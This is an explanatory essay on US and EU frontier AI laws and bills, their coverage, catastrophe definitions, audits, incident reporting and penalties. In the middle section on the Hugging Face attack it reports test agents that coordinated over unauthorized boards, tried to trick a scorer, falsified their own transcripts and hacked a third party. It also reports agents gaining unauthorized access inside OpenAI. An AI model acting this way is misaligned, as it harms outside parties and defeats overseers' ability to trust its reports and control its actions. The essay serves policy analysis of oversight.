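# Laws on frontier AI developers: who is covered, duty of care, audits, shutdown and penalties

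## The laws and bills, and the parts they share

Frontier AI laws place duties on the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. In September 2024, California's governor vetoed Senate Bill 1047, the first US bill of this kind to pass a legislature. California, New York and Illinois have since enacted narrower laws, and the European Union has begun to apply comparable rules under its AI Act. Members of the US Congress have drafted several federal versions, but none has passed.

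The American texts depend on the term *frontier model*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, Senate Bill 315, defines a foundation model as an AI model trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many distinct tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the elementary calculations that chips perform. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which are further rounds of training after the original run. California and New York use nearly the same words. *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, notes that work after the first training run can push a model over the limit even if that run stayed below it.

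SB 1047 defined a "computing cluster" as linked machines with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second. The smallest such cluster would need a million seconds, or about twelve days, to reach 10^26 operations, and longer in practice because no cluster runs at its theoretical maximum. The EU uses a threshold ten times lower, presuming that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training passes 10^25 operations.

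The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), or SB 1047, opens with findings that AI could lead to biological, chemical and nuclear weapons and to cyberattacks if its development is not subject to proper human control. Regulating developers rather than users makes sense because developers are best placed to act on such dangers early. Unlike a customer who rents access, a developer decides whether to train the model, can test it before anyone else has access, and holds its weights, the numerical parameters that are adjusted in training and make up the model.

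In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which gave legislators a more immediate reason to act. *The AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act* (2026), from the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, argues that much of what the public knows about recent loss-of-control incidents comes from companies' voluntary reports.

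### Five choices and four legal terms

Anyone drafting such a law has to decide whom it covers, what those companies must do, who checks them, who can stop a model, and what the penalties are. SB 1047 addressed all five. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, using compute that cost more than $100 million. Their developers had to take reasonable care, the ordinary negligence standard, to avoid an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". An outside auditor would check compliance every year. Developers had to be able to promptly shut down every copy under their control, and California's attorney general could ask a court for an injunction. For the most serious violations, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute, or 30 percent for a repeat offense.

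California's later law, SB 53, requires much less. Large developers must report serious incidents to the state and publish a safety framework, which is a written account of how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. Cooley notes that the law does not require audits or restrict deployment. Much of the dispute in the field is over how many of the missing requirements should be restored, and in what form.

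Four legal terms recur in these texts:

- A **civil penalty** is a sum of money that a company must pay for breaking a statute, without any criminal conviction.
- **Attorney general enforcement** means that the government's chief legal officer brings the case. In Illinois that officer has exclusive authority to enforce the act, according to the law firm Skadden's summary by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, so an injured member of the public cannot sue under it.
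- **Rulemaking** is the process by which an agency writes binding detail under a power that a statute gives it. New York's law gives broad power of this kind to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services. SB 53 has no similar grant.
- **Preemption** is the displacement of state law by federal law.

The two main proposals in the US House of Representatives differ on whether to preempt state laws. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting related to catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists the California, New York and Illinois statutes as examples of what the clause targets. The rival SAFE AI Act would leave those laws in force. Rep. Sara Jacobs calls it "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release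 Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

### The instruments and where they stand

| Instrument | Date | Status | In one line |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | August 2024 (passage) | Dead: Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024 | Reasonable care, yearly audits, shutdown capability |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk | 2024 (adoption) | In application since August 2025; Commission enforcement powers since August 2026 | Risk assessment and mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity |
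| California SB 53 | September 2025 (signature) | In force since 1 January 2026 | Published safety framework, incident reports, whistleblower protection |
| New York RAISE Act | December 2025 (signature); 27 March 2026 (amendment) | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Close to SB 53, with faster incident reports and a supervising office |
| Illinois SB 315 | 6 July 2026 (signature) | Takes effect 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties start 1 January 2028 | Close to SB 53, plus a yearly compliance audit |
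| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | 2026 (enactment) | Law | Standards for private verifiers; a state register of AI auditors |
| Federal FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | 23 July 2026 (introduction) | In House committees; Representative Trahan put forward revisions on 19 November | Safety frameworks, licensed verifiers, emergency orders, preemption |
| Federal SAFE AI Act | 19 November 2026 (outline) | No bill text yet | Safety frameworks, outside checks, emergency powers; states may go further |
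| California AB 1, the ASSURE Act | 7 December 2026 (introduction) | At the start of the legislative process | Would add pre-release risk assessment, embedded evaluators and emergency orders to SB 53 |

New York's law shows how far the state texts have converged. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original RAISE Act on condition that lawmakers amend it the following year. According to Cooley, the amendment removed the yearly audit and a ban on deploying any model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also cut the maximum penalties from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million. The amended law is largely California's with quicker reporting and a stronger regulator. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the same pattern more widely, in which the most demanding state proposals have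 failed while modest ones that mirror what the industry already does have become law.

Illinois fits that pattern only in part, because it kept the California template but restored the audit requirement that New York had just dropped. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) still treats the three statutes as a de facto national standard, since they are similar and a developer of frontier models will operate in all three states.

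Two of the 2026 California laws are meant to help supply the auditors that audit requirements depend on. According to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, SB 813 has a state agency convene working groups to set standards for independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that assess AI developers. AB 1405 creates a register of auditors and forbids anyone not on it to offer or conduct an AI audit. Virginia is at an earlier stage, with HB 797 directing a legislative commission to study and recommend a licensing scheme.

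In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, began with a broad discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) compares the draft's frontier provisions with the state laws. The FRONTIER Act grew out of that effort, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The bill has three sponsors from each party. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no step beyond referral to two House committees as of early September.

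On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on an unpublished Senate draft by the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune, the majority leader. Sources told Gold that no other bill had a chance before 2027. Less than three weeks later, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the November election. Gold also described two proposals that would go much further. Senator Bernie Sanders planned a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development, and Representative Ro Khanna proposed certification of new models, criminal penalties and a new federal agency.

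The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any federal bill that has not become law by then lapses. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors would then have to reintroduce it in the new Congress and restart the committee process. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors were still gathering comments on their text in late November, so they are probably already writing it for the next Congress. AB 1 has more time because California's new two-year session opened the day the bill was introduced.

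### What counts as a catastrophe

The frontier laws concern a narrow class of disasters. Fraud, bias and harm to children mostly fall under other statutes. The definition of that class of disasters determines how much of a developer's conduct the rest of the law can apply to.

| Text | Term | People | Property | Ways the harm can come about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Critical harm | "Mass casualties", with no number | At least $500 million | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons (mass casualties only); cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; serious crimes by a model under limited human oversight; other harms of comparable gravity |
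| RAISE Act, original version | Critical harm | 100 or more dead or seriously injured | At least $1 billion | The same classes of weapon; autonomous conduct by the model |
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | Expert-level help with those weapons; cyberattacks or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight; evading the control of developer or user |
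| FRONTIER Act | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion, leaving out falls in share value | As in SB 53, but any weapons help that is not publicly available counts, and the list of weapons includes cyber weapons |

Illinois uses the SB 53 definition. Some summaries don't reflect the New York amendment. In July 2026, for example, Levi and colleagues still gave the 100-person figure for New York.

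SB 1047 defined a *harm* and imposed a duty to guard against it. The newer texts define a catastrophic *risk* as a "foreseeable and material risk" that the developer's activities will "materially contribute" to a disaster of the stated size. Developers must then describe how they manage that risk. Under this wording, a catastrophic risk can exist and call for assessment long before anyone has been hurt.

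The newer definitions are narrower in other respects. SB 1047 had a catch-all for "other grave harms" of similar severity, and its cyberattack clause covered a "series" of attacks. SB 53 and related measures have a closed list of harms and require the deaths or damage to arise from a single incident. A model that assisted ten thousand separate thefts of $200,000 each would have contributed to $2 billion of losses without meeting that definition, unless a court treated the thefts as one incident.

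The differences are clearest for cyberattacks. Suppose a criminal group follows a model's precise instructions, attacks a power grid and causes $700 million of damage. California's 2024 bill would have counted this as critical harm, as long as an ordinary person could not have found the same information elsewhere. SB 53 would not cover it, because the damage is below $1 billion and because the law's definition includes cyberattacks only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight. Since people directed this attack, SB 53 would apparently exclude it even if the damage were $1.5 billion. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) could cover the larger attack, because it counts assistance "in the development or release" of a cyber weapon.

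All of these definitions leave out harm from information that is already public, but the test for "public" has changed. Under SB 1047, information would have counted as public if an ordinary person could reasonably get it from a source other than a covered model, including a smaller AI model below the compute limit. The Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act rule out foundation models of any size as the source, so a developer could not excuse a dangerous answer by showing that a weaker chatbot gives it too. Both also exclude lawful activity by the federal government.

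A related term, *critical safety incident*, covers the events that a developer must report. The Illinois text counts loss of control of a model, or theft of its weights, only if it causes death or bodily injury. The U.S. House bill does not require such harm in either case. A model that broke out of its test environment and damaged only computers would therefore fall under the federal bill's loss-of-control clause but not the Illinois one. Either text might still cover the incident if the model had deceived its developer to get past monitoring. The Office of California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says it is unclear whether even the attack on Hugging Face met the reporting threshold in the state's SB 53. AB 1 would widen the definition to include the incidents of that summer.

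## The case for transparency first

Some argue that a frontier AI law should begin with disclosure. Developers would have to publish a safety framework, follow it, report serious incidents and leave their employees free to report dangers. The law would not yet require specific safeguards. About six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the publisher Tim O’Reilly (2023) argued in *You Can’t Regulate What You Don’t Understand* that AI regulation should start with mandated disclosures.

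Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) state the view most fully in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) look back on a year of California's law and defend the same approach in *Trust but Verify*, written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow.

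### The veto of SB 1047

The view took its present form after Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) accepted much of the bill's premise. He agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, wanted clear and enforceable consequences for bad actors, and thought the state might have to act alone if Congress did not act.

Newsom mainly objected to how SB 1047 chose which models to regulate. The bill selected them by cost and training compute, but he argued that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous or more so, and that a law covering only the largest ones could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored how people used a model. It applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, regardless of whether the system worked in a high-risk setting,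 made critical decisions or handled sensitive data.

Newsom also wanted rules that were based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and could keep pace with the technology. He pointed to risk studies that federal and state agencies were already conducting, and he feared curtailing innovation in California, which by his count was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Newsom vetoes SB 1047*, found this hard to reconcile with the bill. Mowshowitz read SB 1047 as mainly requiring anyone spending $100 million on a model to write, publish and follow safety protocols of their own choosing. That was a large part of the bill, but it would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm and created a state Board of Frontier Models to oversee development, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer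 Protection (2025) noted in its July analysis of the successor bill, SB 53.

Newsom signed SB 53 exactly one year after the veto, and his first two objections apply to it almost as well. It uses the same compute threshold, and its duties do not depend on whether a model is used in a hospital or a video game. The difference is how much the law requires of the companies it covers. The argument about evidence is the part of the veto message that supports requiring transparency first.

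### "Trust but verify"

After the veto, Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment, to develop that argument. Their working group published its final report in June 2025. The report set out principles under the motto "trust but verify" and did not endorse any particular bill.

The argument starts from the "evidence dilemma" described in an international review of AI safety led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. AI advances faster than research into its dangers. Legislators who act early may impose safeguards that prove ineffective or unnecessary, and Singer, Ziosi and colleagues warn that ineffective policies can then become entrenched. But waiting for firm evidence may leave society unprepared, or a sudden jump in capabilities may make the harm impossible to prevent.

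The dilemma is sharpest for the disasters that frontier laws address. According to Bommasani and colleagues' summary of the Bengio review, there was already clear evidence of harm from scams, biased outputs and privacy violations, while the evidence for AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control was growing but unclear. Some experts thought such risks were decades away, and others expected societal-scale harm within months.

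A duty to disclose lets lawmakers act before settling that disagreement. Developers spend some time on paperwork, which is wasted if the danger proves small, but if the danger proves large, the state learns of it sooner and has information on which to base stricter rules.

According to Bommasani and colleagues, frontier developers have the most complete information about what their models can do and what risks they pose, but methods for testing models are still "nascent and ad hoc". A statute that prescribed a particular test might soon be out of date. In the nine months between the veto and the report, for example, developers got large gains from inference scaling, which means using more computing power when a model runs, in addition to the power used in training. Rules that covered only training would have missed much of that change.

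The working group used historical examples to argue that trusting developers' expertise does not mean taking their word. In 1954 a study by the American Cancer Society showed a 52 percent higher death rate among smokers. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, yet they paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. ExxonMobil's researchers modelled future warming with an accuracy of 63 to 83 percent while the company publicly described climate projections as speculative. In both industries the companies knew more than the public and had a financial reason to withhold what they knew. Bommasani and colleagues add that they do not assume AI companies have the same motives.

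These cases support independent checks better than they support disclosure alone. Outside scientists had published strong evidence against smoking by the 1950s, but the industry cast doubt on it for decades. The paper likewise concludes that "transparency alone is insufficient" and that someone independent must validate what companies claim. It also cites building codes and seat belt rules as regulation that served both innovation and public trust. Those rules require specific safeguards, which is closer to what critics of the transparency-first approach want, although engineers understood fires and car crashes far better than anyone yet understands frontier models.

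The last step in the argument is that publishing a policy makes it enforceable. Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all made voluntary safety commitments before 2025. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes SB 53 as an attempt to turn such commitments into public accountability. Suppose a developer states in its framework that it will not release a model that could help novices make a pathogen until outside testers have tried to break the model's safeguards. If the company then releases such a model untested, California's attorney general can sue over the broken commitment without proving that the testing was necessary or that anyone was hurt. Under a general duty of care, the two sides would first have to argue over what that duty required.

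### From the report to SB 53

SB 53 began as a smaller bill about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. Three weeks after the report appeared, Senator Scott Wiener, who also wrote SB 1047, rewrote SB 53 around the working group's recommendations, according to his announcement, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection then added a requirement for yearly outside audits of whether developers followed their own protocols. The audits would have started in 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow.

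To win over opponents, lawmakers dropped the audits in September, along with whistleblower protection for contractors. They also removed the duty to publish risk assessments of models that a company uses internally, so companies now send the state only confidential summaries. Most of these cuts weakened verification, which the working group had treated as half of the bargain. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called the final version "very light-touch". Anthropic supported the bill, but two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, still opposed it.

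California's SB 53, whose enacted text is reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), places some duties on every frontier developer, meaning anyone who has trained or begun to train a frontier model. It places additional duties on large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

| Subject | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers, in addition |
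|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | No duty | Write, implement, comply with and publish one; review it at least once a year; publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days |
| Transparency report, at or before the release of a new or substantially modified frontier model | Website, means of contact, release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions on use | Summaries of catastrophic risk assessments and their results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and other steps taken under the framework |
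| Internal use of models | No regular report | Send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any catastrophic risk assessment, every three months or on another reasonable schedule |
| Critical safety incidents | Report to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery; within 24 hours, tell an appropriate authority of any imminent risk of death or serious injury | Nothing further |
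| Public statements | Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its management | Make none about compliance with the framework |
| Whistleblowers | Do not silence or punish employees who work on safety incidents for reporting serious dangers or violations; tell them their rights | Run an anonymous internal channel, with monthly updates to the person who reported |

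The ban on false statements exempts statements a company made in good faith and on reasonable grounds. Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, provided they explain the redactions as far as they can and keep the full text for five years. The statute's fines apply only to large developers, so a smaller company that fails to report an incident breaks the law but does not face a fine.

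A framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the measures the company takes once a model reaches them, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights, and the danger that a model used internally might evade oversight. The company must also explain how it reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house.

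### The weak framework

SB 53 sets no minimum standard for any of these answers. A company could comply even if it set its danger thresholds so high that no model ever reached them, or wrote that it consults outside assessors when it sees fit. It could also lower its standards later. The law allows 30 days to publish a changed framework and the reasons for the change, so a developer could apparently weaken a safeguard, release a model the next day and explain the change weeks later.

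Even a strict framework may go unenforced. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), objects that the law has no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement has to rely on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's own suspicions. ARI also quotes Newsom as saying the bill "does a little, not enough".

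One reply from supporters of transparency first is that publication exposes a weak framework to people able to recognize it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *4 ways to advance transparency in frontier AI development* proposed that companies publish safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe. The public and the scientific community would evaluate them and offer feedback, but regulators would not approve them. A company whose thresholds were much looser than its rivals' would have to defend those thresholds to customers, journalists and legislators.

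Transparency works only for what outsiders can see. Redactions limit what they can compare, and the assessments of internal use are confidential. That confidentiality is a serious gap, because the models that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 were still being tested at OpenAI.

The other main reply is that the law is only a first stage. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues write that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". They want California to build its capacity to evaluate models, ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Some people who worked on their report have since moved to organizations with a stake in the outcome. Cuéllar is now at Anthropic, the adviser Dean Ball is at OpenAI, and Michael Chen works for the state office that receives the incident reports. All three finished their work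 on the report before they moved.

I think this is the better of the two replies, but anyone who makes it concedes most of the objection. It justifies weak requirements as a temporary measure, so how convincing it is depends on lawmakers tightening them once evidence arrives. SB 53 itself provides for little of that. Each year the Department of Technology reviews only the definitions of who falls under the law, and it can only make recommendations.

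Newsom has now moved beyond transparency. In September 2026 he ordered state agencies to draw up new AI safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The resulting recommendations, published on 18 November, would have the state rather than the companies set baseline standards and would require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026). Most incident reports would be due within 48 hours instead of 15 days, according to Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026).

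Supporters can fairly say they intended this sequence, with disclosure first and binding standards once the risks were better documented. But alarm over rogue AI incidents prompted Newsom's order, and SB 53 may not have required a report of the best-known incident.

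## The case for binding safety duties and government powers

Other legislators and advocates think disclosure rules are not enough, and some never thought the law should start with them. They want the law to require developers to act safely, whatever their own frameworks promise, and to let officials intervene when a developer falls short.

### SB 1047 and its supporters

In 2024, Senator Scott Wiener put this view into a bill, SB 1047, which the California Senate passed by 32 votes to 1. *SB 1047* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for its June hearing, opens with a letter from current and former employees of frontier AI companies. They warned that the companies had "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" and doubted that corporate governance could overcome those incentives. They asked the companies to be more open, but the bill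 would also have regulated the companies' conduct.

As it stood that June, the bill required developers to do three things before training a model: secure it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol naming tests that would give reasonable assurance against critical harm. Before using or releasing the model, they had to assess whether it could cause such harm and put reasonable safeguards in place. They could not release a model that still posed an unreasonable risk, and they had to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Lawmakers later softened some of these duties, for example by replacing reasonable assurance with reasonable care.

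The bill's supporters argued that these demands were modest. Their page *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* said that leading developers already did similar testing, and that under the bill they would assess their own models without waiting for an agency's approval. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the requirements "the bare minimum" that Californians should expect. The sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. Trade associations including the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill.

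If developers already took these precautions, the law would have changed little at first. It would have mattered later, when a company that had fallen behind a rival was tempted to drop them.

The supporters' case was weaker on evidence. They conceded that no existing model could cause the disasters listed in the bill, and said only that models trained in the next couple of years might. In his veto message, Newsom addressed this weakness directly by calling for an empirical basis.

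### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether AI agents can exploit known software flaws. An agent is a model that uses software tools to work through a task on its own. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work in isolation. A fault in the benchmark made some agents' tasks impossible.

Many of those agents looked for ways to cheat, and while doing so found a channel for communicating. Hundreds then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which had no part in the test. The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization.

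| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Agents start using unauthorized message boards during training, by OpenAI's account |
| 26 June | A model first gains administrator access to an internal OpenAI software repository, by OpenAI's account |
| 8 July | Agents in the ExploitGym test set up the main message board |
| 10 July | An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials and shares them |
| 11 July | Hundreds of agents join the attack and gain access to Hugging Face's servers |
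| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off the agents' access |
| 26 August | METR publishes its findings |

About 1,200 agents used the board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 took part in the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent quickly joined. METR found that agents recognized in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because it might help the group.

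The agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could trick it into passing impossible tasks. Stealing answers mattered less because they already had a way to produce correct ones, which they had developed within four hours, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by the Redwood researcher on the team. But they believed the scorer would also read the logs of their actions to check how they had obtained those answers, a check OpenAI had never set up.

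That belief led the agents to work on falsifying their own transcripts. About 7 percent of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that METR examined contained falsified entries. All the falsifications METR noticed were small tests, but it could not rule out better-hidden ones. The agents also divided up the work. One sent hundreds of assignments to others, and some ran experiments to get results that would help the group, even though doing so was likely to ruin their own tasks.

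The incident is good evidence that a developer can lose control of agents during a test and that agents can cooperate in ways nobody planned, but it is much weaker evidence about catastrophe. METR did not assess the extent of the damage, and none of its findings suggest harm close to the 50 casualties or $1 billion in the statutes. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, still called the incident "a major warning shot" that might be the last.

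How the facts came out mattered to legislators almost as much as the facts themselves. The investigators worked at OpenAI for six days, at the company's invitation. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation would cover and could remove non-public information from the report, although METR stated that it had flagged any important redaction. The agreed scope did not include how the behavior arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked or whether its planned fixes would. It also left out the earlier message boards and a later breach of OpenAI's own systems. METR disclosed that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future had affected its judgment calls in drafting the report and negotiating redactions, but it stood by its conclusions.

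According to The Decoder, METR had earlier called for much broader inquiries after such incidents to trace the behavior back to particular training runs, which might take weeks or months. No law required OpenAI to allow either kind of inquiry.

The political response was quick but uneven. By mid-September, Senate negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models, though their draft would also have overridden state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Those talks stalled. In California, legislators questioned AI executives at an October hearing and called for a "comprehensive" set of safeguards (Leathley, 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*). The state sued OpenAI over the attack in November.

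### The case for AB 1

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan chaired the Assembly committee that backed SB 1047 in 2024, and later introduced AB 1, its successor in spirit. Two advocacy groups, the Secure AI Project and Encode AI, are co-sponsoring AB 1. Encode AI, then called Encode Justice, also sponsored SB 1047. The bill's supporters start from the weakness in SB 53 that events over the summer exposed. "Public accountability cannot rely simply on the companies' willingness to share information," Bauer-Kahan wrote when introducing the bill.

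AB 1 would shorten the deadline for reporting a critical safety incident from 15 days to 24 hours, and to one hour if lives are at imminent risk. Under the 15-day deadline, a company that discovered the attack on Hugging Face on 11 July could have waited until 26 July to report it, almost two weeks after Hugging Face had cut the agents off. A report within 24 hours could have reached the state while the attack was still going on.

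Developers would also have to assess a model for catastrophic risk before using it internally and before releasing it. The internal assessment matters because the July attack came from models running inside OpenAI. But the attack also came from a safety test, and a developer cannot assess a model's hacking ability without such tests. A duty to assess would therefore have helped only if it had also led OpenAI to contain the test better.

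The bill's other main additions are state-assigned evaluators for large developers and emergency orders from the Office of Emergency Services. An evaluator with good access might have learned in May, two months before the attack, that agents were using unauthorized message boards. This is speculative because OpenAI has not published everything its staff knew at the time.

In *RTFB*, a reading of the new California bills, Mowshowitz (2026) strongly endorsed AB 1, expecting its authors to fix some technical problems. The Assembly's speaker, Robert Rivas, is a co-author. AB 1 is no longer the most demanding proposal in Sacramento. Senator Josh Becker's SB 27 would limit how much computing power developers may devote to AI research and development, set minimum spending on safety, and delay the use of new models in AI research. White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety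 bills* that Attorney General Rob Bonta appeared with Becker to present SB 27. Another bill, SB 11, would impose an outright moratorium.

The day's bills would also make developers criminally liable if their models escape human control, according to Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026). Newsom and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra support new rules, though in 2024 Newsom vetoed a bill whose requirements the Assembly committee had called the bare minimum.

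### Amodei's outline for a federal law

Part of the industry has also come to support binding rules. Anthropic supported the state disclosure laws, but wrote in its June 2026 *Policy on the AI Exponential* that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "more serious and binding regulation" (Quartz, 2026) and compared AI to cars, aircraft and medicines.

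On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five elements for federal legislation. They would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, according to the summary by Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post:

1. Developers would assess risks whenever a frontier model enters training or internal use, as well as at release, and would disclose serious incidents.
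2. The government or licensed outside bodies would test models, with the power to block both releases and internal training.
3. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's, as bank supervisors do.
4. Developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. This "speed limit" is aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better AI systems with less and less human involvement.
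5. Capability thresholds would block the training or deployment of models whose safety and security had not improved to match.

Amodei rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. His essay also opposes using federal law to cap state safety rules or shield companies from liability. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes these passages in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and agrees on both points. The power to block training goes further than a draft bill that Anthropic reportedly gave lawmakers in October. That draft limited government action to imminent, catastrophic risks, according to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026).

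Leaders of other AI companies also supported constraints on AI, but none of their statements, as described in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), adopts Amodei's five items. On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans, with developers proving their safeguards before crossing each threshold. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed a British call for a global pact on human control of AI. Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman said there was "no path forward without regulation".

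*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes the plan's reception outside Anthropic as "chilly". David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of advisers on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford but startups cannot. He also said such rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. As Parekh describes the proposal, however, it would not cover those models. The charge is stronger in the case of a company approaching the frontier, which would have to pay for tests and evaluators out of much smaller revenue than OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

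### Why act before the harm

The case for binding duties rests partly on the size of the possible harm. Courts usually make a careless company pay after an accident, and the prospect of paying encourages care. That incentive weakens once the damage exceeds what the company could pay.

Suppose a developer worth $50 billion runs a 1 in 1,000 risk of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected cost to society is $1 billion, but the developer can lose no more than $50 billion, so its expected loss is only $50 million. A safeguard that removed the risk for $200 million would be worth five times its price to the public, but the developer would lose money by paying for it. A legal duty to install the safeguard solves this problem, provided officials or courts can tell which safeguards are worth requiring. The example also depends on the 1 in 1,000 figure, which nobody can yet estimate with much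 confidence.

The case for binding duties also rests on competition, since a developer that delays a model for safety bears the loss alone while its rivals can use the time to catch up. Amodei (2026) warned of a commercially driven race to the bottom in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the September essay that preceded the outline. By the end of that month, the leading companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House. In November, Amodei argued that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law".

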